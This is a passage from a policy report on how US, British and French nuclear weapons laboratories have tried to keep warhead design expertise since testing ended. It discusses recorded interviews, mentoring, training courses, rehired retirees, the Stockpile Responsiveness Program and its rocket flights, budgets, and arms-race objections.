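Interviews are most useful for the reasons behind past decisions. Engineers seldom write a report on the option they rejected, and a successor who doesn't know why they rejected it may try it again. Knowing the reason for a rule also helps a laboratory tell when the rule has stopped making sense. If an engineer explains that a scratch limit was set because of the gauges available at the time, a laboratory with better gauges can reconsider it. But people asked about a decision after thirty years may give a tidier account than they would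 have given at the time, and colleagues who have told the same stories for years may not correct them.

The Los Alamos team developing the W93, a new warhead for submarine missiles, now documents its decisions as it makes them, to try to record some of the reasons before people forget them. This also avoids relying on experts to agree to interviews near retirement, but it requires busy people to write candidly about options that failed, in files their managers can read.

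Recordings are much less useful for teaching judgment. A newcomer can watch an expert decide about the two scratches and hear the reasoning, but the next part will have a different flaw, and the expert in the video cannot point out that the new case only looks similar. An instructor could make the video more useful by stopping it before the expert's verdict and asking the newcomer to decide first. That would show whether the newcomer agreed with the expert, though not whether the expert was right. A large video library may have the same gap as the textbook that the designer gave up on after trying to write down everything he knew.

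If recordings could pass on judgment quickly, training should take less time now than it did in the late 1980s, before the big interview projects began. Leslie Sherrill, a physicist at Los Alamos, says in the 2026 magazine that it takes five to ten years to become truly productive in weapons design physics. Designers in the late 1980s gave much the same range. This comparison is rough, because both figures are impressions and today's newcomers have to learn without nuclear tests. Training might have taken even longer without the archives.

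### Whether anyone has measured the benefit

No laboratory appears to have published an evaluation of whether staff who use these recordings make better decisions than staff who do not, though classified evaluations may exist. The 1998 auditors counted tapes, documents and dollars, but not how many people watched the tapes. Schaeffer's *WRS Capabilities Booklet* (2025) lists knowledge capture among the duties of the Los Alamos division that runs the archive, but gives no figures for the archive's use.

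Each new member of the W93 team must work through an online collection of selected material. Staff who helped create the collection estimate that it saves each employee 55 hours of searching, which is the closest thing to a measured benefit. They were judging their own product and do not explain how they reached the figure, but it is plausible for someone new to a huge archive. The estimate does not measure how well people use the information they find.

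The negative evidence is also limited. Pantex officials dismissed their videotapes without publishing any data, and Sandia's engineers may have ignored 1,500 hours of video because it was hard to search rather than because it was worthless. Los Alamos National Laboratory says the records in its Rocky Flats archive fill part of the gap in knowledge but not all of it, which fits most of this experience.

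A laboratory could assess the value of its archive fairly cheaply by giving two groups of newcomers the same problem from an old weapon, letting only one group use the recordings and Terrier, and comparing their answers with the result of a later nuclear test. The organisers would have to hide the report of that test from both groups, which Terrier's access controls should make possible.

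## Mentoring, rehiring retirees and phased retirement

A mentor can correct a newcomer's reasoning about a fault that neither has seen before, which a recording cannot do. In 1999 the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise, or Chiles Commission, reported that the weapons laboratories had trained people for half a century mainly through mentoring and on-the-job work, and it recommended that they continue. But it doubted that there were enough experienced staff with enough spare time to teach everyone the sites needed to hire.

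### Mentoring pairs

In the simplest arrangement, a manager assigns a newcomer to a senior colleague in the same specialty. In 2005 GAO found that Y-12 paired new staff with senior workers for their first six months, while the newcomers rotated through several jobs. At Savannah River, scientists and engineers above a certain level had to mentor someone to be considered for further promotion.

Six months of rotation can teach newcomers who does what and whom to ask, which is the start of what Sims called transactional knowledge, but it is far too short to teach a designer's judgment. The promotion rule gives busy people a reason to mentor, although it is much easier for a manager to check that a mentoring pair exists than to find out what the junior member has learned.

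What the mentor and newcomer do together probably matters more than how the manager matched them. A mentor who only meets the newcomer for lunch once a month can pass on useful advice, introductions and stories about old failures. But the mentor may never discover that the newcomer trusts a code in conditions where it is unreliable, because that comes up only when somebody has to decide whether to use a result. If they work on a real problem together, the newcomer does a calculation, explains why the answer looks right, and hears where the mentor would have been more careful. This reasoning follows from how people acquire tacit knowledge, but nobody seems to have tested it by comparing the two kinds of mentoring at a weapons laboratory.

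The Chiles Commission suggested shared tasks that did not need a new nuclear test, such as checking how stockpile weapons were ageing, designing non-nuclear experiments, and re-examining old tests with odd results. According to GAO, mentoring at Livermore included reanalysing past tests, and some of the mentors were retirees. Managers there said this had sometimes produced fresh insights for the whole programme. An unexplained result makes good teaching material because the mentor doesn't know the answer either, so the newcomer sees how an expert behaves when unsure.

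Mentoring costs money because two people are working on one person's job. A RAND study by Werber and colleagues found that NNSA sometimes "double billets" its own federal posts, paying both a departing employee and the replacement for a period of overlap. Managers at the contractor-run sites told GAO that tight budgets could rule out such an overlap. McAllister describes a related obstacle at the laboratories, where project sponsors are reluctant to fund staff who are not already experts in the subject. A newcomer without that funding can still have a mentor, but they have no work to share. Her evidence comes from a discussion among 12 specialists, most of whom work on protecting nuclear materials and sites, so the problem may be better or worse among designers.

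Delays in hiring and clearance also reduce the time a mentor and a newcomer have together. In 2005, personnel managers wanted to hire replacements two or three years before the expert left, but a security clearance took one to two years. That left at most two years, and possibly none, for classified work with the expert, while a designer needed at least five.

Mentors are also short of time. In an internal NNSA review from 2022, some sites estimated that their middle and senior managers spent up to half their time "managing" NNSA's federal programme managers (Department of Energy, 2024). The sites may have exaggerated, since they were complaining about their own supervisors, but these managers include some of the people best placed to teach.

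Relying on a single mentor and newcomer is also risky, because the newcomer may resign or may copy the mentor's mistakes along with their skill. One official told Werber and colleagues that the government needed to move beyond passing knowledge to one individual, and suggested video or training events. These would reach more people but convey mostly facts and reasons. Giving each newcomer two or three mentors would cost more but preserve judgment better, particularly if the mentors sometimes disagreed.

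Mentoring fails when the senior person has nothing to teach. McAllister reports that mid-level Air Force personnel sent to nuclear security posts were often learning the job alongside the juniors they might have trained. The laboratories could have a milder form of this problem if people with three years' experience have to train the next group of hires.

### TITANS and other courses

Universities cannot teach the classified parts of weapons physics. Los Alamos began teaching them in October 1996, four years after the last American nuclear test, in a formal course called the Theoretical Institute for Thermonuclear and Nuclear Studies, or TITANS. The commission found that the course was still in a pilot phase in 1999 and had no measures of success. By 2005 it was a three-year programme taught by senior scientists. Laboratory officials compared it to earning a doctorate and encouraged staff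 to take it, but did not require it.

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, 10 to 15 students from the theoretical design and computational physics divisions spend up to 20 hours a week on TITANS for three years. At 46 working weeks a year, that is at most 2,760 hours per student, or about 1.4 years of full-time work. A whole class could therefore take 14 to 21 years of staff time, not counting the instructors'. The program takes a lot of staff time, but it teaches several people at once and does not depend on whether a particular mentor explains things well.

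Lectures suit explicit knowledge, such as the physics, the history of past designs and the use of the codes. Students can also pick up some judgment when an instructor marks their homework and asks why they chose a certain approximation. But the instructor has usually picked a homework problem because it can be solved, and already knows the answer. In weapons work, a designer often has to decide first whether a problem is worth solving, and a student could do very well in the course and still be poor at that.

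John Scott, who leads the theoretical design division and teaches on TITANS, recently tried putting part of a class online. Students could study some of the material in their own time and submit classified homework electronically, which avoided the strict rules for handling secret papers. He plans to record lectures and add online material to every TITANS class. The course may become better at teaching judgment if instructors use the time they save to discuss students' reasoning, but if they spend it on other work, students could end up with recorded lectures and less contact with the experts.

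Other courses are broader and shallower. Sandia started an intern programme in October 1998 to show 12 new employees how the whole weapons programme worked and where Sandia fitted in. The course initially lasted two years, but had been shortened to one by 2005. Since 2019, about 4,000 Los Alamos employees have taken an orientation course of two online sessions and three half-days in a classified classroom. It gives people from different specialties some common vocabulary, but is not expected to train them as designers.

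The W93 team's online collection, which includes checks on what newcomers have understood, saves each of them an estimated 55 hours of searching. The low end of the current estimate for becoming productive in weapons design physics is five years, or 10,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year, so the collection saves about half of one percent of that time. Courses can make the training period better organised, but there is no sign yet that they have shortened it.

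### Bringing retirees back

Laboratories can rehire retired staff part-time, pay them as consultants for particular tasks, or give them unpaid associate status so that they can keep visiting. Part-time employees have regular contact with their successors and a manager who can tell them to teach. Laboratories pay consultants only when they need them, but a project leader may hesitate to spend money on a question that could turn out to be trivial. Unpaid associates cost the least, but the laboratory can't require much of them.

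Like the veterans in the recording projects, returning retirees can explain old decisions. The Chiles Commission recommended asking former engineers why they had chosen a material or manufacturing process, particularly one the plants could no longer obtain or repeat.

The commission also wanted a small Nuclear Weapons Workers Reserve, modelled on military reserves. Its members would have left weapons work but still have skills that took years to learn. They would keep their clearances, be paid for staying available, and return for a week or two each year. The commission insisted that they do "real work, side-by-side with current workers", because listening to briefings would not maintain their skills. Two weeks a year might be enough for a machinist to stay familiar with a technique, but a designer would find it much harder to keep up with changes in the codes. GAO's 2005 account describes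 retirees teaching and archiving at individual sites rather than a national reserve.

Several rules complicate such arrangements:

- **Pensions.** A retired federal employee who takes another federal job normally has the pension deducted from the new salary, unless the government grants a waiver. Laboratory staff have contractors' pensions, with separate rules on when a person can draw one and keep working.
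- **Clearances.** The Department of Energy ends a clearance when the holder no longer needs it. If a laboratory loses touch with a retiree for several years, it may have to wait for a new investigation before it can ask a classified question.
- **Conflicts of interest.** Former federal officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they played a substantial part. Most laboratory retirees were never federal officials, but a laboratory still has to be careful with a consultant who also advises one of its suppliers.

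Even without these rules, a laboratory may lack adequate contract arrangements for keeping retiring experts as senior advisers. McAllister notes that NNSA's 2022 review listed this among the problems still to be solved. GAO found in February 2025 that NNSA had acted on many of the review's recommendations but had no process for monitoring progress.

A retiree who does too much of the work can also prevent a successor from learning it. Current employees told the commission that retirees too often wanted to do the work themselves. A manager with a deadline may reasonably give a calculation to a retiree who can finish it in a day, rather than to a successor who would need two weeks and might get it wrong. If this continues for several years, the retiree may be 80 and the successor will never have done the calculation alone. The laboratory's work may be excellent during this time, so managers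 have no obvious reason to change anything.

A manager can reduce this risk by having the successor do the calculation and write down a conclusion before the retiree sees the work. The retiree then comments, and the successor remains responsible for the answer. This is slower, but it also produces a record of how often the retiree found a serious mistake, which would show whether the successor was improving, at least in the retiree's opinion.

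Some retirees return in oversight roles. The Department of Energy review describes NNSA programme offices with about a dozen federal staff each. In most of them, support contractors outnumber federal staff two to one. The review adds, anecdotally, that a number of these contractors are former senior laboratory or plant staff, who now demand data and answers from the teams they used to manage. The government gets supervisors who know which questions to ask. But admitting confusion is a large part of learning from an expert, and an engineer is unlikely to do that with a former boss who is now checking the work.

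The commission also wanted retirees to serve on independent panels reviewing the work of active designers. Retirees have an advantage as reviewers because their careers no longer depend on what they conclude. The commission wanted the laboratories to keep them up to date with advances in the field, because a reviewer who stopped work fifteen years ago may object to a method for reasons that no longer apply.

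### Phased retirement

Under phased retirement, an employee moves to part-time work while drawing part of the pension. The laboratory keeps access to the expert while a successor takes over, and the expert's clearance never lapses.

Congress authorised phased retirement for federal employees in 2012, and the scheme opened in late 2014. Eligible employees work half-time for half pay, receive roughly half their pension, and must normally spend at least a fifth of their working hours mentoring. In a 20-hour week, the minimum is four hours of mentoring, or about 200 hours a year. This could be enough to hand over the contacts and unwritten procedures of an administrative job. For a designer, reaching 10,000 hours at that rate would take 50 years, so the mentoring requirement could add only a little to an apprenticeship someone else was already providing.

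Only a few hundred of the roughly two million federal civilian employees joined the scheme in its first several years. Each agency decides whether to offer it, a manager has to approve each application, and many agencies were slow to write the necessary policies. Employees can also stay on at full salary or retire with a full pension instead.

The scheme does not cover the people who design American warheads, because they work for the contractors that run the laboratories. A contractor could set up something similar under its own pension plan, but NNSA has to approve certain changes to pay and benefits. Approval can be quick. In 2000, NNSA took about a month to approve higher salaries and hiring bonuses for computer scientists at Los Alamos, though it refused to pay their relocation benefits.

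Laboratories have rehired retirees part-time to much the same effect as phased retirement, and some staff have made their own exit gradual by retiring late. NNSA managers told GAO in 2005 that staff at or past retirement age had stayed on partly to train newer workers. Late retirement costs the laboratory less than paying both a retiree and a successor, but the expert still has the old job to do, and the successor may have to wait for it.

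Werber and colleagues point to an alternative at NASA, where senior employees can leave their normal role for a two-year project in which they apply and record what they know. The successor can take over the old job immediately, while the previous holder is still nearby to answer questions. A weapons laboratory could also add a junior colleague to the project for the expert to teach.

### Evidence that successors became competent

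Most of the published evidence shows that the sites hired people and ran programmes. In 2005, GAO judged their efforts "generally effective" based on turnover and hiring figures, a review of workforce planning, and interviews with 20 managers. Fifteen thought they had enough skilled staff at the time. Twelve expected to have enough over the next ten years, three did not, and five were unsure. The managers knew their staff far better than an auditor could, but they were judging programmes they helped to run.

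NNSA officials told GAO that average age and the percentage of vacant posts were good indicators of how well the contractors were recruiting, developing and keeping critically skilled people. These figures may reflect recruitment, but they don't measure what new designers have learned.

Werber and colleagues found only small-scale efforts to pass on knowledge, and they did not test what successors had learned. In May 2024 GAO reported that NNSA had not regularly used performance measures to judge its efforts to recruit and keep its own federal staff, and that it did not collect its contractors' exit-survey information, which might help explain why people leave.

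An NNSA advisory committee looked at exit surveys from the laboratories, plants and other sites in 2024. According to McAllister, it found that slow career progress was a main or secondary reason for leaving, and that median tenure had fallen from 12 years to eight over the previous five to ten years. If a designer takes five to ten years to become productive, a laboratory could be losing people just as they reach that point. But the figure covers every kind of job, and a burst of hiring also lowers the median tenure of current staff, even if nobody leaves sooner.

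Better evidence would come from watching successors work without their teachers, as when the Glasgow physicist repeated the sapphire measurement at Stanford. In a plant, a supervisor can similarly inspect a new machinist's part, and the Chiles Commission noted that weapons engineers still had their traditional ways of checking their work after nuclear testing ended.

Designers could no longer rely on nuclear tests, so the commission wanted expert review to replace testing as the way to judge their training and competence. It said the reviewers should be senior designers and engineers from both design laboratories who had test experience and were not directly involved in the work under review. Such a panel could give a newcomer an unfamiliar problem, without the mentor present, and compare the newcomer's reasoning with its own. The laboratories may do this in secret, but they do not appear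 to have published any results.

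## Keeping skills in use: prototypes and the Stockpile Responsiveness Program

A newcomer could satisfy a panel of senior reviewers without ever having taken a weapon from first idea to finished object. The full cycle involves proposing a concept, designing it, engineering the parts, finding out whether a plant can make them, and certifying the result. Supporters of prototyping argue that people keep these skills only by going through the whole cycle, and that a life extension programme covers too little of it. Engineers in such a programme replace some of a warhead's parts but keep its basic design, so they don't have to choose between rival concepts.

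Scheber (2025), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that favours a strong nuclear arsenal, argues that life extension exercises only a few critical skills at a time. He wants prototypes or new warheads for training, and more experiments, because he thinks designers depend too much on simulation. The National Academies similarly found in 2015 that nobody had thoroughly exercised the skills of designing a nuclear explosive package, the part of a warhead that produces the explosion, in more than 20 years. The laboratories' big experimental machines gave designers useful feedback but did not exercise all the skills.

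In 2012 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had been more positive about life extension, calling work on the W78 missile warhead an "uncommon opportunity" to give the next generation hands-on experience. The laboratory was promoting its own programme, but the two views are compatible, because an engineer can learn a lot from replacing a part without learning how to choose a warhead's design.

### The Reliable Replacement Warhead competition

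The Reliable Replacement Warhead gave designers their first big chance after 1992 to practise that choice. Congress started the programme with $9 million for fiscal 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* (2007). Cold War designers had packed as much explosive power as possible into a light warhead, which left some designs close to the point of failure. The new warhead could be heavier for its power, so designers could use wider margins, safer materials and parts that were easier to make.

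Two teams competed, one from Los Alamos and Sandia's New Mexico staff and the other from Livermore and Sandia's smaller California site. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Warheads*, they produced preliminary designs between October 2005 and March 2006 and then developed them in more detail. A designer who joined at 28 just after the last American nuclear test would have been about 41 when the competition began, so most of the younger team members had probably never tested a weapon. Los Alamos wrote at the time of a "new cadre" of physicists and engineers working on the warhead.

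The Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Pentagon and NNSA, judged the competition. In January 2007 the council was leaning towards a hybrid of the two designs, according to Physics Today's *Future of US nuclear weapons a tangle of visions, science, and money* (2007). In March it chose Livermore's design. Thomas D'Agostino, then NNSA's acting head, explained in Physics Today's *LLNL gets RRW* (2007) that the design had a "robust test pedigree" and was more closely tied to past nuclear test data, which he called "the gold standard".

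That was a sensible way to choose a warhead that nobody would test, and it gave young designers a reason to study the old tests closely. But it also rewarded them for staying close to their predecessors' work, and a congressional committee had already required any new design to stay within limits that past tests had validated. The competition therefore gave designers more practice in adapting proven ideas than in judging unfamiliar ones. The programme never reached engineering development, so they never found out who was right.

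Congress ended the Reliable Replacement Warhead program for reasons that had little to do with training. A House committee thought it premature to keep designing a warhead before the government had a revised nuclear strategy that justified one. NNSA's ambitions may also have hurt its case. The winning design was meant for submarine missiles, but the Arms Control Association reported longer-term plans to replace possibly every American warhead over 30 years or more. Physics Today's *Academies urge new weapons designs* dates the cancellation to 2008, amid charges that the warhead was unnecessary and would harm efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

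In 2015 the National Academies still credited the competition with producing innovative designs. Physics Today reported that they also urged the laboratories to assemble actual devices and test them without a nuclear explosion, so that designers would "close the loop" by learning whether their designs were practical.

### What the law requires

Later that year Congress created a standing programme of practice that did not depend on approving a particular warhead. The defence act for fiscal 2016, which became law on 25 November 2015, set up the Stockpile Responsiveness Program alongside stockpile stewardship. The act gave it five objectives, and Congress added the sixth in December 2017. As they stood after that change, in the U.S. Code's *Stockpile responsiveness program*, the objectives were:

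1. Keep in practice every capability needed for all phases of a weapon's life, at NNSA's sites and in the relevant parts of the Pentagon.
2. Transfer knowledge, skills and "direct experience" from one generation of designers and engineers to the next.
3. Periodically demonstrate these capabilities, including through prototypes, flight tests and plans for certifying a weapon without a nuclear test.
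4. Shorten the time, and reduce the cost, of reaching an engineering prototype and production.
5. Practise the coordination between NNSA and the Pentagon.
6. Keep the ability to assess other countries' nuclear weapons and build prototypes of them, and to test those prototypes without any nuclear yield if necessary.

The second objective addresses the loss of tacit knowledge most directly, though nobody can transfer direct experience. The third objective gives younger staff the chance to have failures of their own, since hearing a veteran describe a failed test is not enough.

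Stephen Judd, who managed the programme at Los Alamos, dates its beginning to 2018, more than two years after the law. Its regular funding was $69 million in fiscal 2025 and $70 million in 2026, according to the Department of Energy. The W93, the new warhead for submarine missiles, received $807 million in 2026, more than eleven times as much.

### ReDX-1

On 11 August 2021, a small commercial rocket carried a Los Alamos payload to the edge of space, about 60 miles above the New Mexico desert, in a flight called ReDX-1 (Responsive Development Experiment). According to *Launching partnerships* (Phippen, 2021), the laboratory wanted the flight because tests over the Pacific cost roughly $100 million each and needed Navy ships and ground stations, so staff could seldom try an idea, see what went wrong and try again.

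The laboratory hired UP Aerospace, a family-owned company in Denver, to supply and launch the rocket. Los Alamos engineers built the payload, a cone 12 inches high and 10 inches wide that held an antenna, instruments and a power source. It would separate from the rocket in space and send its readings to a satellite passing in a different direction, with about four minutes to make contact.

Justin McGlown, a 35-year-old mechanical engineer who built small satellites, joined to help design the inside of the payload. Two months later he became team leader, though he had never led a team and everything he had worked on had been meant to stay in orbit. This payload had to come back, so specialists from the laboratory's materials division designed a silicon-based shield to protect it from the heat of re-entry. It also had to land in a precise place, so the team added a 17-pound block of tungsten,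 no larger than a coffee cup, to make it fall nose first.

Matthew Tucker, a programme manager, said the laboratory had wanted someone to help lead this launch and then lead later ones, and had deliberately teamed veteran scientists with early- and mid-career staff. McGlown said he received a lot of helpful guidance. But he was responsible for the result, unlike a successor who watches a returning retiree do the calculation.

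The payload reached the satellite, sent back more data than the team expected, and landed almost intact, buried two feet deep in the desert. In June 2025 McGlown was flight lead again, this time for a full-size payload that the laboratory had designed, built and tested in three years, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Launch helps ensure the readiness of nation's nuclear weapons stockpile* (2025).

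The sixth flight in the series took place in November 2025. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Los Alamos conducts rocket launch to test new concepts* (2026), the project lead, Jim Wren, says such launches can happen about every six months, while traditional flights take place only once every few years. The six flights were about ten months apart on average, less frequent than the two a year that the laboratory planned in 2021. They are also cheaper than flights over the Pacific. In *Flying high over the Land of Enchantment*, Gibson (2024) reports Judd's estimates of $5 million to $10 million a flight, compared with $50 million to $100 million over the Pacific.

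### Whom the flights train

These flights give mechanical engineers, materials specialists and communications experts the experience of committing to a design and seeing it succeed or fail. Judd told Gibson that "both confidence and humility come from experience" and that he was looking forward to failures. Designers, who are responsible for the physics of the nuclear explosion, get much less from the flights. The flights also exercise skills that were never the most at risk of being lost, because the laboratories kept testing non-nuclear parts, and complete systems fitted with mock nuclear packages, after 1992.

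They may do more for what Sims called transactional knowledge. About 100 people from 10 to 15 Los Alamos divisions work on the programme, and the engineer Jordan Shoemaker described weekly meetings in which physicists and engineers try to agree on something that works and that a plant can build. According to *KCNSC manufactures critical payload vehicle for test rocket*, the plant for the June 2025 flight was the Kansas City National Security Campus, whose New Mexico branch 3D-printed the titanium body. The first body took a year and a half. "Did you know that you can't weld titanium in open air?" Judd asked Gibson. An experienced titanium welder knows this, but a laboratory scientist may learn it only by asking someone to make a titanium part.

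Some of the work planned for 2027 is closer to a designer's job. The Department of Energy's budget request includes hydrodynamic tests to help certify new concepts, and an exercise to assess whether the laboratories could certify warheads with interchangeable modules. A separate intelligence programme runs a design study, now in its ninth round, in which early- and mid-career designers work on weapons unlike those in the American stockpile. This study is probably the most useful of these exercises for developing judgment, because participants cannot just follow a familiar American design.

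Faster tools could give engineers more practice or less. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* describes a project, separate from ReDX, in which the laboratories and the Kansas City plant designed, built and tested several flight vehicles between October 2025 and March 2026, work that would normally take about two years. AI tools designed the internal structure, including sensor placement. An engineer who can go through four cycles in the time one used to take will see many more results. But if the software makes the design choices, the engineer gets less practice in making them and may find it harder to notice a bad one.

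### The 2025 law and the new programme

The U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025, moved the Stockpile Responsiveness Program to section 6131 of title 10 of the U.S. Code and changed two of its objectives. NNSA must now demonstrate its capabilities "continually" rather than "periodically", and the list of ways to do so now includes integrated system demonstrations. The first change is smaller than it looks, because the law already required NNSA to "continually exercise" the underlying skills, but it makes it harder to count one prototype every few years as enough.

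The other change, to the fourth objective, may matter more. The objective no longer mentions shortening the path to a prototype. It now concerns developing technologies that can be used in a life extension or new warhead programme and might make it faster or cheaper. An exercise that taught people a lot but produced nothing for a real weapon would fit the old wording better than the new.

The same section of the act created a separate rapid capabilities programme to develop new or modified weapons, with the goal of completing the first production unit within five years of starting a project. NNSA responded in its 2027 budget request by proposing a programme called Rapid and Advanced Capabilities, which would take three parts from one older programme and one part from another, leaving the rest of both in place.

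| Part of the new programme | Where it came from | 2026 regular funding | 2026 one-off funding | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile Responsiveness | Engineering and Integrated Assessments | $70.0m | $80.0m | $174.5m |
| Studies and Assessments | Engineering and Integrated Assessments | none | $80.0m | $153.3m |
| Advanced Certification and Qualification | Engineering and Integrated Assessments | $61.9m | none | $65.4m |
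| Integrated Demonstrators | Weapon Technology and Manufacturing Maturation | $13.3m | none | $106.0m |
| Total | | $145.2m | $160.0m | $499.2m |

One table in the request swaps the 2027 figures for the first two parts. Under either set of figures, the Stockpile Responsiveness Program would get at least twice its regular 2026 funding. NNSA also plans to move ReDX out of the program and into Integrated Demonstrators.

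The $499 million request is about 64% more than the $305 million provided the year before (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*). More than half of that $305 million was one-off money from the 2025 budget reconciliation act. The request is more than three times the previous year's regular funding, so NNSA is asking Congress to make a temporary increase permanent and then add to it.

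Congress had not settled the matter by 14 July 2026, when the Congressional Research Service last updated its account. The armed services committees of both houses had approved bills authorising roughly the total NNSA requested, but the money comes from appropriations bills. The House Appropriations Committee's bill proposed 20% less than the request for weapons work as a whole. It did not cut the management of existing and planned warheads, but it cut many other programmes. The Senate Appropriations Committee had not yet produced a bill.

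### New warheads as practice

Each design laboratory now has a real warhead for its younger staff to work on, which could make exercises less necessary. Los Alamos is designing the W93, and NNSA plans to begin its engineering development in fiscal 2027. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* describes the W93 as the first new American nuclear weapon under development in nearly 30 years. It will have 11 flight tests. Livermore has the W87-1, for the new Sentinel land-based missile. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) calls the W87-1 the first modern warhead to be "100 percent newly manufactured".

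The plants probably gain the most. According to the Department of Energy's request, NNSA has not used some of its processes for making components for more than 30 years, and it stopped using others for safety reasons. It plans to replace these with new technologies and is restarting some lapsed work with uranium at Y-12. A large order for parts that must meet a specification gives machinists and chemists steadier practice than an occasional prototype. The designers' gain is harder to judge, because a newly manufactured warhead can still follow an old design, and NNSA calls the W87-1 a modification.

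Warhead programmes also move slowly. Livermore expects the first W87-1 in fiscal 2033. A designer who joins at 28 in 2026 will be about 35 by then, and will have joined too late to help choose its concept. Someone who stays eight years, the median tenure across the sites, might see only part of one warhead's development, but could take two prototypes like the three-year ReDX payload from first sketch to recovered hardware.

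A prototype also leaves more room for mistakes. A manager with a delivery date has good reason to give the hardest decision on the W93 to the most experienced person available. On a training flight, the manager can give the hardest decision to the person who most needs to learn. New warheads therefore provide more practice, and more important practice, but newcomers may make fewer of the hard decisions that build judgment. Prototypes are a useful supplement as long as there are people to run them, and with NNSA's present workload there is a real risk that the big programmes will take all of those people.

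Williams (2026), the head of NNSA, told Congress that the agency would no longer define itself solely by scientific stewardship and would focus on weapons production. If the funding lasts, the shift could end the long shortage of practice. But designers' training would then depend on political support for new weapons, which Congress can withdraw quickly, as it did with the Reliable Replacement Warhead.

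### The arms-race objection

Opponents of new nuclear weapons have long suspected that building prototypes to keep designers in practice is a way of getting new weapons. When NNSA chose Livermore's design in 2007, Gusterson (2007), the anthropologist who studied that laboratory, wrote that arms control advocates had "long dreaded" the announcement. They worry that designers who have built a prototype will want to see it in service, and that officials will find it easier to approve a weapon that is already partly built. Rival governments cannot tell a training device from the first model of a new warhead, so they may respond with new weapons of their own.

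George Shultz, a former secretary of state, and the physicist Sidney Drell gave the main reply in a 2007 letter quoted by the Congressional Research Service. They argued that research on replacement warheads should go ahead because it was fairly cheap and "need not be viewed in any way as an eventual commitment". Later events support them, since both laboratories did the design work, Congress then refused to go further, and the United States never deployed the warhead.

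Supporters of the Reliable Replacement Warhead also argued that a country able to make dependable new warheads could keep fewer spares in storage. That is plausible, but this ability reassures a rival only if the government then gives up the spares, which the responsiveness law does not require.

The objection has become stronger since December 2025. NNSA still says the Stockpile Responsiveness Program is an exercise that does not produce weapons for the stockpile. But the programme now leads the way for a new team that is supposed to have prototypes ready for "accelerated acquisition and fielding" if the government wants them. Liang finds hints of three new weapons in a separate $100 million budget line, and two of them may match studies in the reorganised programme. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would authorise up to two new or modified weapons. Analysts in Moscow or Beijing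 who read the American documents would be right to treat a 2027 prototype as a possible future weapon.

It is less clear whether the exercises themselves feed an arms race. Russia and China can already see the United States working on seven warheads, and a few rocket flights in New Mexico add little to that. The stronger objection is that Congress can no longer easily fund the practice without also funding a faster route to new weapons. Limiting the programme to devices barred by law from entering service would address much of that objection. It might also train people better, since nobody would have to worry about a failed prototype delaying a real warhead.

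### Whether anyone became a better designer

The published results of the Stockpile Responsiveness Program are mostly about rockets. LaGraffe's *Office of Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)*, a set of NNSA slides, lists a commercial flight capability as the program's accomplishment. Los Alamos reports the number of flights, their cost and how quickly staff prepared them. These figures are relevant to the program's fourth objective, which was about time and money, but they do not measure the second, the transfer of skill between generations. Neither NNSA nor the laboratories appear to have published any measure of that transfer.

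McGlown led a team for the first time in 2021, was flight lead for a much larger payload four years later, and was a senior project leader by January 2026. His managers had watched him work and evidently came to trust him more, which suggests the experience helped. But they first picked him because they thought he could lead, and he might have risen just as fast on another project.

Similarly, no one has published a follow-up of the people who worked on the Reliable Replacement Warhead. A designer who was 35 during that competition is about 55 now and could be running part of the W93 or W87-1 program. The laboratories could check whether reviewers find fewer serious mistakes in these veterans' work than in the work of colleagues of the same age who spent those years on life extension.

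The flights allow a simpler test of whether practice improves judgment. Before each launch, everyone on the team could write down what they expect the instruments to record and how far off they might be. Each team probably includes some people who have flown a payload before and some who have not. If practice helps, the experienced members should predict better and judge their own likely error more accurately. They might also do better because managers had kept the best people on for the next flight, and managers would have to allow for that when comparing the groups.

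## How Britain and France kept design expertise

British and French designers have no rival laboratory at home and far fewer past tests to draw on than the Americans, and the two countries dealt with this differently. Britain kept a single type of warhead in service for a generation and turned to the American laboratories for data and criticism. France designed two new warheads after it stopped testing, using a kind of design it had tried in its final tests.

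### AWE after the last British test

Britain's current warhead entered service in 1994 on the American-made Trident missiles that its submarines carry. In *Science of nuclear warheads*, O'Nions, Pitman and Marsh (2002) explained how the British programme planned to maintain the warhead without testing. Only 19 of Britain's 45 tests had taken place in the previous 35 years, so even before testing stopped, a British designer could expect to see fewer than one British test a year.

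O'Nions and colleagues conceded that the codes AWE had in 1991 were not fully reliable on their own. They planned to improve the codes' physics and compare the results with new experiments, old test data and warheads withdrawn from service for examination. They added that this work would have to go ahead without the people who had designed and tested the Trident warhead.

A designer who joined AWE at 28 in 1981 would have completed ten years of training just as British testing ended, and would have been 67 when the government announced a replacement warhead in February 2020. A colleague who joined at 28 in 1992 would have been 56 by then, and could have spent most of a career at AWE without designing a warhead that went into service.

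Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) still needed people who could design a warhead, because the government had decided in a 1998 review to keep that ability. AWE's scientists studied how warheads age and improved the simulation codes, while its engineers modified the existing warhead into the current version, the Mk4A.

By the mid-2000s AWE also had to replace an older generation. According to a Ministry of Defence document obtained by The Independent, many staff had joined in the 1970s to modernise Polaris, the missile system that Trident replaced. Someone who joined at 25 in 1975 was 56 in 2006. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Future of the UK's Strategic Nuclear Deterrent*, from December 2006, records that AWE planned to add about 350 people a year and that the government was investing an extra £350 million a year.

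Nick Bennett, a senior ministry official, told the committee that by about 2002 the government had to act or lose the ability to maintain its existing warheads. He was defending a large investment, so he had reason to make the earlier position sound desperate. Still, the admission was awkward for the ministry, and it suggests that the government had let AWE run down for a decade after testing stopped.

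Bennett said that AWE was mainly short of project managers and had little trouble recruiting physicists. Poor project management had left the site with a waste-treatment building that cost £147 million and never opened.

### Whether maintaining a warhead keeps designers in practice

Opponents of nuclear weapons suspected that the new staff and machines were really for a new warhead. The Independent reported that a recruitment video had strengthened their suspicion. In the video, Clive Marsh, who had co-written the 2002 article, spoke of developing "our overall warhead design and assurance capabilities". Bennett told MPs that the capabilities for maintaining the old warhead and designing a new one were "indistinguishable".

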